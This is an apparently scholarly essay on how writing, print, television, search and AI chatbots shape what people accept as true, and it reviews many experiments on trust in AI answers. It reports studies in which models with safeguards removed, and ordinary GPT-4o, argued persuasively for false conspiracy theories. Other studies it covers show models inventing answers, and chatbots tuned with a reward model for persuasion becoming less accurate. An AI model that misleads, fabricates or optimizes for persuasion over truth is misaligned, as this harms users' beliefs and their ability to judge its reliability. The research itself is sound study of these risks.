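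In the first of three rounds of testing reported in *Literacy without Schooling*, Scribner and Cole (1978) gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults. The tests included the kinds of sorting and reasoning tasks on which other researchers had based claims about literacy. People with more years of school did better, but those who could read only the Vai script did no better than those who could not read at all.

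The second round tested whether literacy makes people more aware of how language works. Participants defined words, reasoned from syllogisms and explained what was wrong with ungrammatical sentences. Those who knew the Vai script did slightly better on some tasks, most consistently on the grammar questions. Scores on the different tasks hardly correlated, so there was no sign of a single underlying ability that literacy might have improved.

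Scribner and Cole then stopped borrowing tests from laboratories and watched what Vai readers did with the script. Mostly they wrote letters, which taxis carried between towns. They also kept business accounts and recorded who had given what at funerals. A letter writer has to tell an absent reader what the letter is about, and one farmer said that a good letter begins by making the reader understand that it will inform him. So the researchers taught people a simple board game and had them explain it to someone who had never seen it. Vai readers gave far more of the necessary information than nonreaders, and they usually started by saying what kind of game it was.

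The script also leaves out tone and the spaces between words, so readers try out strings of syllables aloud until the words become clear. In the researchers' tests, experienced readers were better than anyone else at understanding recorded sentences broken into separate syllables, but they had no advantage when the recordings kept whole words together.

These results seriously weakened the strong version of the literacy hypothesis, which held that learning to read and write makes people reason more abstractly. Among the Vai, literacy improved the particular skills people practiced. Even on the tasks where readers did best, some nonreaders matched them.

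Goody and Watt's argument about Greece still partly holds, because the Vai used writing for different purposes. The Vai had no tradition of producing texts for wide distribution, and so no long series of books in which writers attacked earlier writers. Scribner and Cole accepted that people who write critical analyses of texts might well become more analytical, but they objected to the idea that this follows from literacy wherever it appears. Their study also can't show that schooling caused the higher scores, since the people who went to school may already have differed from those who didn't.

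If the same pattern holds for AI, how people use a chatbot should matter more than how many hours they spend with it. Someone who uses one to find flaws in a draft is practicing a different skill from someone who pastes its answers into email. A study that finds no average difference between users and nonusers could be mixing these two kinds of user.

### Print

Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing helped bring about the Renaissance, the Reformation and modern science. Scribes introduced new errors with every copy, so a text tended to get worse as it spread. A printer could issue hundreds of nearly identical copies, so scholars in different cities could discuss the same page, report mistakes and see them corrected in the next edition. Eisenstein called this typographical fixity and considered it "a basic prerequisite for the rapid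 advancement of learning".

Print also made it easier to compare sources. One of Eisenstein's examples is the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who in 1563, as a teenager, watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close to each other. He owned printed tables based on Ptolemy's astronomy and others based on Copernicus's, and could see that both had the date wrong, one by about a month and the other by days. Few astronomers a century earlier could have compared rival tables so easily. A University of Oregon course page, *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, gives the example of Bibles that printed the oldest versions next to each other. The London edition of 1657 included Hebrew, Samaritan, Greek, Syriac and Arabic, so readers could see where the versions disagreed.

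Adrian Johns attacked this account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), arguing that early printed books were no more fixed or reliable than manuscripts. Printers pirated each other's work, corrected pages partway through a run and bound the old and new sheets together. Even a famous author could lose control of a text. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the star observations of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, against his wishes, and Flamsteed later got hold of most of the copies and burned them. Peter Stallybrass, a historian of the book, reports that most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis.

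On this view, a reader in 1650 had little reason to believe something because it was in print. Johns looked for episodes in which people were still arguing about properties that now seem inherent to print, such as the reliability of an edition, and concluded that people had to create that reliability. Johns says writers did this partly by forming groups that could license books and so mark them as creditable, founding learned periodicals whose rules limited the power of printers and booksellers, and trying to regulate how people read as well as what they published. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, did much of this, and its journal began in 1665.

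Eisenstein answered the point about errors by noting that early printers issued lists of corrections, which are useful only if most copies contain the same mistakes in the same places. Readers could therefore find and report errors more easily in print than in manuscripts, even when there were many. The two positions are more compatible than the quarrel suggests, because the press made easy comparison possible but people still had to organize it.

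Seventeenth-century scientists had cues besides the printed page, including social rank, which they took as a sign of honesty. In *A Social History of Truth* (1994), Steven Shapin argued that English science in this period relied on the word of gentlemen. As Freiman explains, people believed that a gentleman was free of the financial pressures that might lead a merchant or a laborer to distort the truth. The chemist Robert Boyle, for example, discounted the reports of working divers who contradicted his theory by saying that they felt no great pressure deep under water.

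Rank was an obviously flawed cue, since a laborer who had been underwater knew things about conditions there that Boyle did not. Over the following centuries, scientists came to rely more on published methods, replication and review by other experts, though an author's reputation still counts. Printing alone can't explain that change, because scientists were already printing their work when they relied on the word of gentlemen. This history also supports Cabitza and Colombo's reply to the critics of AI, that reliability depends on the practices around a technology. But those practices took a long time to develop, and meanwhile many readers believed unreliable books.

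### Television

The media critic Neil Postman argued in *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) that television had made entertainment the test of public argument. He described an 1854 debate in Peoria, Illinois, in which Stephen Douglas spoke for three hours and Abraham Lincoln then suggested that the audience go home for dinner before hearing his reply. Postman thought print had taught such audiences to follow a long argument and ask whether it was true. He argued that television taught later generations to ask whether the speaker was appealing, and that even serious news programs changed topics too quickly for viewers to evaluate anything.

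This is a claim about standards because Postman thought viewers would carry the habit into politics, religion and school. He supported it with examples, but nobody tested how much of the seven hours the Peoria crowd followed. Debates of that period were also social outings, with drink and brass bands.

In *Sound Bite News*, Daniel Hallin (1992) measured how long American network newscasts let people speak uninterrupted when covering presidential elections. The average fell from 43 seconds in 1968 to 9 seconds in 1988. A candidate can state a position in nine seconds but can hardly give a reason for it.

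The figures measure what broadcasters showed, not what viewers would accept. Hallin attributed the change to better editing technology, campaigns that wrote lines for the cameras, and networks' discovery that news could be profitable. He also thought some of the later reports were better journalism, because reporters analyzed what candidates said instead of passing it on. The trend may have started before television. *Quoting Practices, Path Dependency and the Birth of Modern Journalism* (David Ryfe and Markus Kemmelmeier, 2011) found that quotations from politicians in American newspapers were about half as long in 1916 as in 1892.

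An experiment by James Druckman comes closer to measuring how people judge. Only weak survey evidence supports the popular story that people who watched the first Kennedy–Nixon debate in 1960 thought Kennedy had won, while people who heard it on the radio preferred Nixon. The radio listeners may also have leaned toward Nixon before the debate began. In *The Power of Television Images* (2003), Druckman randomly assigned participants, few of whom knew much about the debate, to watch it or listen to the soundtrack. Those who watched were more likely to say Kennedy had won, and they relied more on their impressions of the candidates' personalities in deciding who had done better.

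Druckman found that people who watched the debate gave more weight to personality than people who listened to it, and because he assigned them at random, the difference can be attributed to the pictures. But he measured it right after a single debate. Viewers may have relied on personality because the screen gave them more information about it, then gone back to giving it its usual weight when they next read a newspaper. They also learned more from the debate than the listeners did, which doesn't fit Postman's view that television makes people think less.

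Television may also have made some people stricter about evidence. After the crime drama *CSI* began in 2000, American prosecutors complained that jurors now expected DNA or fingerprints in every case and acquitted guilty people when they didn't get them. Donald Shelton, a Michigan judge, tested this idea with Young Kim and Gregg Barak in *A Study of Juror Expectations and Demands Concerning Scientific Evidence* (2006). They surveyed 1,027 people who had been called for jury duty but had not yet heard a case. Forty-six percent expected scientific evidence in every criminal case, and 22 percent expected DNA evidence in every one. People who watched *CSI* expected more than people who didn't.

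The researchers also described 13 situations and asked people how likely they would be to convict in each. Viewers and nonviewers differed in only four, and not in a consistent direction. Viewers had higher expectations, but not a reliably higher threshold for a guilty verdict. Shelton suggested that jurors' expectations came from advances in technology generally, and from news about DNA as much as from drama.

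Real verdicts give the prosecutors little support either. In *Investigating the "CSI Effect" Effect*, Simon Cole and Rachel Dioso-Villa (2009) compared acquittal rates before and after the show began and found no convincing evidence of a jump. But jurors' standards could have risen without changing the acquittal rate, because lawyers adapt. A prosecutor who expects jurors to want fingerprints may order more tests, explain to the jury why there are no prints, or offer a plea bargain.

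The lawyers' complaints also assumed that wanting forensic evidence is unreasonable, but if a crime laboratory can test a weapon cheaply and the police haven't had it tested, a juror has some reason to ask why. Some forensic methods, however, are much less reliable than they look on television, so a juror who asks for more forensic evidence may still judge it badly, for example by giving a bite mark the same weight as a DNA match.

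### Web search

Search engines resemble chatbots more than the older media do, because people use them to answer their own questions. *Searching for Explanations* (Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil, 2015) reports nine experiments on how searching affects people's sense of what they know. In the basic version, some participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, and others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could explain the answers to unrelated questions, such as why cloudy nights are warmer, without looking anything up.

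The searchers rated themselves higher, although nothing they had found was relevant to the new questions. The difference remained when the other group read the same explanations without searching for them, and even when the searches turned up no answer. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people confuse knowledge they can find with knowledge they have. Emmaline Drew Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh replicated the basic effect in a new series of experiments, reported in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023).

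This resembles Thamus's complaint about people who seem to know things, except that here people are fooling themselves about how much they know. Their standards would also have changed if overrating their own knowledge led them to accept weaker arguments from others, for example because they think they would have noticed a mistake. The experiments did not test that, and they measured confidence within minutes of a search.

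Internet access can also make people more cautious. In *Answers at your fingertips* (2015), Amanda Ferguson, David McLean and Evan Risko asked people general-knowledge questions and let some of them look up any answer they said they didn't know. Those participants were less willing to answer from memory. When checking is easy, people may reasonably want more certainty before trusting a guess. The internet therefore seems to raise or lower confidence depending on whether people have just searched or only know that they can.

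The better-known research on search engines concerns memory. *Google Effects on Memory*, by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner (2011), reported four experiments. In one, participants typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who believed it would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. Another suggested that hard questions make people think of computers. After trying to answer such questions, participants were slower to name the color in which words such as "Google" were printed, as if the meaning had distracted them.

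In 2018, Colin Camerer and many colleagues reported repeating 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and they did not reproduce the color-naming result. The finding about saved files has held up better, but Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm found it only when participants had reason to trust that the computer would save their work (*Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information, if the saving process is perceived as reliable*, 2021).

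That condition makes the effect look more like the rational deference that some philosophers defend than like decline, because people stopped memorizing only when they had a dependable record. Remembering less also differs from judging less carefully, although people who remember fewer facts may miss more false claims.

### Telling a medium's effect from everything else

Television reached American cities at different times, partly because the government stopped licensing new stations between 1948 and 1952. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used the delay to compare children who were otherwise much alike. Those who had television from an early age did no worse on school tests as teenagers, and possibly slightly better. The study didn't measure how people judge arguments, but this kind of comparison can separate the effects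 of a medium from those of the wealth and politics of the places that adopted it.

Historians cannot isolate the effects of writing and print as cleanly, because other changes happened at the same time. Greek cities were building courts and popular assemblies while their citizens were learning to read. Luria's participants got schools, collective farms and new political offices within a few years. Printing spread through Europe during religious wars and the growth of trade. Language Log's *One question, two answers, three interpretations* discusses the argument of the psychologist James Flynn, who used Luria's interviews to suggest that people acquired the habit of reasoning about purely hypothetical situations fairly recently. If he is right, a standard of judgment has changed for whole populations, but schools, office work and smaller families may have contributed along with books.

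Standards of evidence can change, but it is harder to tell which medium changed them. Institutions' expectations also mattered. Schools rewarded pupils for reasoning from a premise they had not checked, and scientific societies eventually rewarded authors for describing methods that others could repeat.

AI companies train chatbots on people's reactions to their answers, so a change in what people find convincing could alter the next model. Editors and producers in older media also watched their audiences, through sales and ratings, but they needed months or years to respond, and a printed book stayed the same however its readers reacted.

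## Experiments on what makes an AI answer convincing

Chatbots are easier to test than writing, print or television were, because researchers can change one feature of an answer, such as its length or its links, and compare how people react. The difference in reactions is an estimate of how much weight people give that feature. If researchers include both right and wrong answers, they can also see whether the feature helps people tell the two apart or only makes them accept more of both.

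### Explanations and their length

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option, and that probability is a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right. Users see only an explanation, which may sound equally confident whether the probability was 95 percent or 45. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information people miss when they have only the explanation.

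The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The models were right on only 50 to 63 percent of the questions because the researchers had picked questions across the whole range of the models' confidence.

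To measure calibration, they sorted the answers into groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total number of answers. If someone is 90 percent sure of 60 answers, of which 36 are right, and 50 percent sure of another 40, of which 20 are right, the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.18. The calibration gap is the difference between people's error and the error of the model's own probabilities. People's error was much larger for all three models, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

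The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the models' probabilities and people's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models' probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who had read the standard explanations scored about 0.6.

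In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations in three lengths and with three levels of stated confidence. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Participants were less confident when the model said it was unsure and more confident when the explanation was longer. But the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements.

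Participants had little else by which to judge the model's answers. Those who answered the multiple-choice questions themselves chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, and the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

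Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They kept only the cases in which the wording fit the probability the model assigned to its answer, such as "I am not sure" when the probability was low. In those cases both gaps narrowed, so people judged the model's reliability better. But their own answers were no more accurate, because someone who learns that answer C is doubtful still has to know which of the others is right.

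In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy ran experiments in which people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI simpler than a conversational one. Showing the AI's confidence helped people judge when to rely on it but didn't improve their final predictions. Wording that honestly conveys an AI's confidence therefore seems most useful to people who can look up the answer or leave the question open.

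In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. In their main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers took the questions from children's books of surprising facts and kept only those that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

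The table shows the percentage of participants who gave the right answer. The first two columns of figures are the experiment's results. The other two combine those results for an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
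| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 62.7 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 | 47.7 | 72.1 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 31.8 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | 79.9 | 23.1 | 51.5 | 74.2 |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale of 1 to 7. When responses included no sources, explanations of right and wrong answers received nearly the same average rating, 5.52 and 5.51.

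Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a correct answer without an explanation or sources, 71 percent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask. When it explained its answer, 28 percent did, whether the answer was right or wrong. This fits Nguyen's idea that a feeling of clarity ends inquiry.

Sources did the most to protect people from wrong answers. But if people reacted to a more accurate AI as they did to Theta, explanations alone would produce more right answers than sources alone once the AI was right more than about three quarters of the time. A designer who tries only to reduce over-reliance could therefore leave people with more wrong answers overall. People might react differently to a better AI, and Kim and colleagues suggest testing this.

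Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, the AI answered yes to the Brazil question but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People accepted the answers with contradictory explanations 70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. Chenglei Si and colleagues had reported similar results in 2023 from a smaller fact-checking experiment with 16 people per condition. Explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, and contradictions reduced this effect.

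Sperber and his colleagues would expect people to notice contradictions, and 19 participants did mention them when asked why they had disagreed with Theta. But most people accepted the contradictory answers, even though the responses were only a paragraph long and spotting the contradictions took no special knowledge.

### Citations

The sources in that experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one had a fair chance of discovering a mistake. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked usually agreed with it. They gave the right answer 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had sources but didn't click, and about 20 percent when there were no sources. Because people chose whether to click, some of this difference may reflect how careful they already were.

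*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how citations, including irrelevant ones, affect trust. Each of the 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Among those who saw citations, some got links from a web search related to the answer. Others got links that the researchers took at random from other people's questions, so an answer could cite a page on an unrelated topic.

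Answers without citations averaged 7.73 for trust, answers with one citation 8.10 and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for demographic differences, a relevant citation added about 0.39 points compared with none, and a random one about 0.13. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust. That is true of their averages, but random citations had only about a third of the effect of relevant ones, so at least some people paid attention to what the links were.

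The researchers also recorded when participants moved the mouse over a citation to see its web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10 percent. Random citations increased trust only when participants didn't check them. After checking one, participants trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citation (7.55 and 7.73, a difference that could be chance).

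People generally gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Checking may have reduced trust, or people may have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues expected the second, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them.

The researchers did not record whether ChatGPT's answers were right, so the higher trust may sometimes have been deserved. Participants gave higher ratings to answers about politics, and the researchers suggest this is because people asked political questions in ways that invited answers they already agreed with. If so, people were most trusting on a subject where, as Nguyen's account implies, they may never find out they were wrong.

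Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) that links made people trust AI search results more, even when the links were incorrect. Their experiment was preregistered, meaning they published their plan before collecting the data, and its sample represented the US population.

Citations in published writing also let other people check the sources, so a reader who doesn't check them can hope that somebody else has. But a chatbot writes most of its answers for one person, and if that person doesn't check the links, probably nobody will.

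### Conversational tone

Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a friendly, conversational style makes false information more believable. They gave 477 people what they said was a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one prompt from a list, and it replied with misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

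Liao and Sundar traced the effect to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. People who apply it are warier of what a machine tells them. A conversational style made people less likely to think of the assistant this way, so they trusted it more.

The researchers also varied whether people could check the information. One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had to press a verification button before continuing, one could choose whether to press the button, and one had no such tool. McVerry reports that trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and that nearly half of those given the choice pressed it.

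People who chose to press the button may already have been suspicious, so the tool may not account for all of their lower trust. Requiring people to press it is a better test because it removes that choice. But everything the assistant told people was false, so lower trust was always the right reaction, and a button that made people doubt everything would have produced the same result as one that helped them catch errors. To tell these apart, researchers would need to include true answers and see whether people still trusted them after checking.

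Many people start out with some distrust of AI. Li and Aral found that, on average, people trusted AI search results less than ordinary ones, despite the effect of links. Simon Myers and Jim Everett ran four studies with 2,604 people on moral advice, where there may be no agreed answer to check. Participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones. They also trusted both less when the advice followed utilitarian principles, which judge an action by the total good it does and can justify harming one person to help several.

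Participants considered both the source of moral advice and the principle behind it, rather than simply deferring to AI. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human advisor. But they were judging advisors described by the researchers, and few people encounter chatbots through such descriptions. A user who has had a pleasant conversation with a chatbot about a family problem may feel less of the distrust that Myers and Everett measured, particularly if Liao and Sundar are right about tone.

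### The number of factual claims

The number of facts an AI offers best explains how persuasive it is in conversations about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to move them toward one side, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

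In each conversation, the model followed one of eight sets of instructions. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, while telling it to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two techniques that psychologists have used successfully between people did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

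The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. One version of GPT-4o averaged more than 25 when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.76, but the plausible range was 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be much weaker. Telling a model to use facts may also change more than the number of claims it makes, for example by making it sound more expert.

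The participants couldn't verify 25 claims in nine minutes, and the number of claims turned out to be a poor guide to their quality. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing relevant facts runs out of good ones. Readers with strict standards are right to want facts, but people who respond to the number of facts will be most easily persuaded when they have most reason to check them.

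The researchers also used a reward model to make chatbots more persuasive. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose from at least 12 possible replies at each turn. With openly available models, this made the chatbots 2.32 points more persuasive and added about one claim per conversation. The researchers did not design the reward model to favor facts, but the replies that changed people's minds tended to contain more claims. Other research suggests that ordinary raters also reward assertive text.

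*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with people experienced at persuasion and found that the number of claims accounted for much of AI's advantage. People who made more claims were also more persuasive than those who made fewer. Readers may therefore be giving facts the same weight they always have, while chatbots can supply far more facts than any human opponent.

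The regression in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) shows only that claims and persuasion are correlated. People who know more facts about an issue may also argue better in other ways.

### True and false arguments

If people judge the facts in an argument as well as count them, an AI arguing for something true should persuade them more than one arguing for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control behavior. They then discussed it with an AI that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. A fact-checking program rated 91 percent of the theories false.

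In the first experiment, 1,092 people discussed a conspiracy theory with a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued against it and rose by 13.6 when the model argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. Belief fell by 12.9 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued in favor.

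Participants also thought better of the AI that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory, and said it gave them more new information. This may be partly because they had picked theories they found half believable, so the misleading AI was agreeing with them.

True arguments were more likely to change people's beliefs by a large amount, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. False arguments tended to persuade many people that a theory might have some merit, while true ones led a smaller number to give it up.

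The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims made in support of the theories fell from 22.8 percent in the second experiment to 5.9 percent. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.55 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by about 11. The instruction therefore removed most of the harm and little of the benefit, but some harm remained because a model can choose true facts that point toward a false conclusion. Someone who controls the model's instructions and wants to spread a conspiracy theory would also leave this one out. Some newer models offer more protection, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

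Costello and colleagues conclude that the truth had no consistent advantage in what people believed but a stark one in what they were willing to share. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the conversations against the theories had a large positive effect on what they wrote, while the conversations in favor had little effect. One explanation is that people set a higher threshold for what they say in public, where being wrong could embarrass them, than for what they privately find plausible. If so, the same person could look gullible in one experiment and careful in another without changing their standards.

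### Whether these weights are new

These experiments show which cues persuade people now. They can't show that people weigh those cues differently than they used to, because none of the experiments has an earlier measurement to compare with. People probably gave weight to length before chatbots existed. Steyvers and colleagues cite research going back to 1984 suggesting that people can find longer messages more persuasive even when the extra length adds no substance, and a recent experiment that found the same for reviews of scientific papers. A person who trusts a long chatbot answer may be applying a rule they learned from books and teachers.

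A few results concern changes over time, mostly over a few minutes. Ding and colleagues expected participants to check fewer citations as they went through their ten questions, but found no such trend. They also expected people who looked at a random citation to trust later answers less, as theories of vigilance would predict, but this didn't happen either. This is a weak test, because few people looked at a citation, and those who did saw only a web address.

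Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants a month later and found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on their opinions remained. This doesn't necessarily mean that their standards for judging arguments changed.

Costello and colleagues found that people whom the AI had persuaded of one conspiracy theory also became more inclined to believe others that the conversation never mentioned. This could reflect a change in standards, if people lowered their threshold for believing conspiracy theories in general. But they may have reasoned, with the same standards as before, that if the government hides one thing, it probably hides others.

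Afterward, the researchers told these participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this left belief in the original theory 5.8 points below where it had started. The reversal may show that people are willing to respond to evidence, but the correction also came from a fluent AI offering plenty of facts, so some participants may have believed whichever AI they talked to last.

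## Experiments on whether AI use lowers the bar for accepting an answer

How often people say "I don't know" when they're unsure is a clue to where their acceptance threshold lies, because someone with a strict standard will leave more questions open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that tested whether people suspend judgment less when an AI can answer for them. Quattrociocchi and Capraro's earlier work on epistemia had contrasted people with language models in how they suspend judgment.

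### Questions that the AI gets wrong

Each participant answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could leave any answer blank or write that they didn't know, and the researchers counted either as suspending judgment. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

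The researchers wanted the AI to give wrong answers, because when an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may have learned the answer without lowering their standards. So they chose details that people rarely write about online and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always made something up. For example, it said that Monica drives an Alfa Romeo in one reply and a Fiat in two others, but she drives a Toyota. Three better-known models also got her car wrong but were often right on the other questions. The experiments therefore show how people react to wrong answers but don't measure how often a chatbot would give them one.

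In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult an AI model declined 6 percent. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of the requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved replies. In the repeat, people without AI declined 44 percent of the questions, and those with access to the replies declined 3 percent.

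Three larger experiments added payment for accuracy. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the percentage of questions that people declined to answer and the percentage that they got right.

| Set-up | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
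| AI on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| AI on request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| AI on request, no confidence ratings | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| AI on request, no confidence ratings | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| AI shown automatically | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| AI shown automatically | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers that they would have reached alone. The unpaid participants seem to have copied most of the replies they saw. The unpaid groups scored between 7 and 11 percent, close to what someone would have scored by copying every reply. That score would be about 6 percent, because one of the three saved replies about the turtle said it was green, which the researchers accepted as correct. It would be 11 percent if they also accepted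 a reply that described a white and blue uniform as white.

Participants were also much more confident with AI. On a scale of 0 to 100, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 29.6 on average without AI and 75.9 with it.

Payment made people rely on the AI a little less. In the experiment with confidence ratings, unpaid participants requested advice on an average of 5.4 of the six questions, and paid participants on 4.9. The researchers thought that asking for confidence might have encouraged guessing, and that people might have forgotten about the money, so they dropped the ratings and reminded paid participants of the payment rule at every question. Unpaid participants then requested advice on 5.3 questions and paid participants on 4.5. Paid participants also declined to answer more often than unpaid ones, but still far less often than people without AI.

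Marcoccia and colleagues preregistered a prediction that payment would make people decline questions more often, but less so when they had AI. None of the three experiments showed this interaction. With the reminders, for example, payment raised the share of declined questions by 9 percentage points without AI and by 6 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In relative terms, payment had a larger effect on people with AI, who declined more than four times as often when paid, compared with about 1.3 times for people without AI. Motivation therefore partly explains why "I don't know" nearly disappeared, and people can still suspend judgment when they have a reason to.

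In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries now appear above search results. Unpaid participants declined to answer only 1 percent of the questions, compared with 35 percent without AI. The result was similar when people had to ask for the AI's answer, probably because unpaid participants asked for it on nearly every question anyway.

### A lower threshold, or an answer that seems good enough

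Marcoccia and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that having a fluent answer at hand lowers people's threshold for responding. Another possibility is that the threshold stays the same and the AI supplies an answer that meets it. For example, someone who has never seen *Momo* has nothing to write about the turtle until a chatbot produces a complete, confident sentence describing it as gray.

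The payment rule makes it possible to work out where the threshold should have been. If p is the chance that an answer is right, a person who gives it gains this much on average:

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 cents

The result is positive only when p is above 0.5, so people should answer only when they are more than 50 percent sure. Paid participants with AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so answering made sense to them even without a lower threshold. Their mistake was to think they were probably right when they were right only 17 percent of the time. This is an extreme case of the poor calibration that Steyvers and colleagues measured. On average, the rule would have cost them about 38 cents over six questions, compared with 7 cents for people without AI.

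The paid participants without AI look more lenient by this measure. Their average confidence was 37.7, yet they answered 79 percent of the questions. Even if they had rated every declined question at zero, their average for the questions they answered would have been about 48, so they must have answered many that they should have declined by their own estimates.

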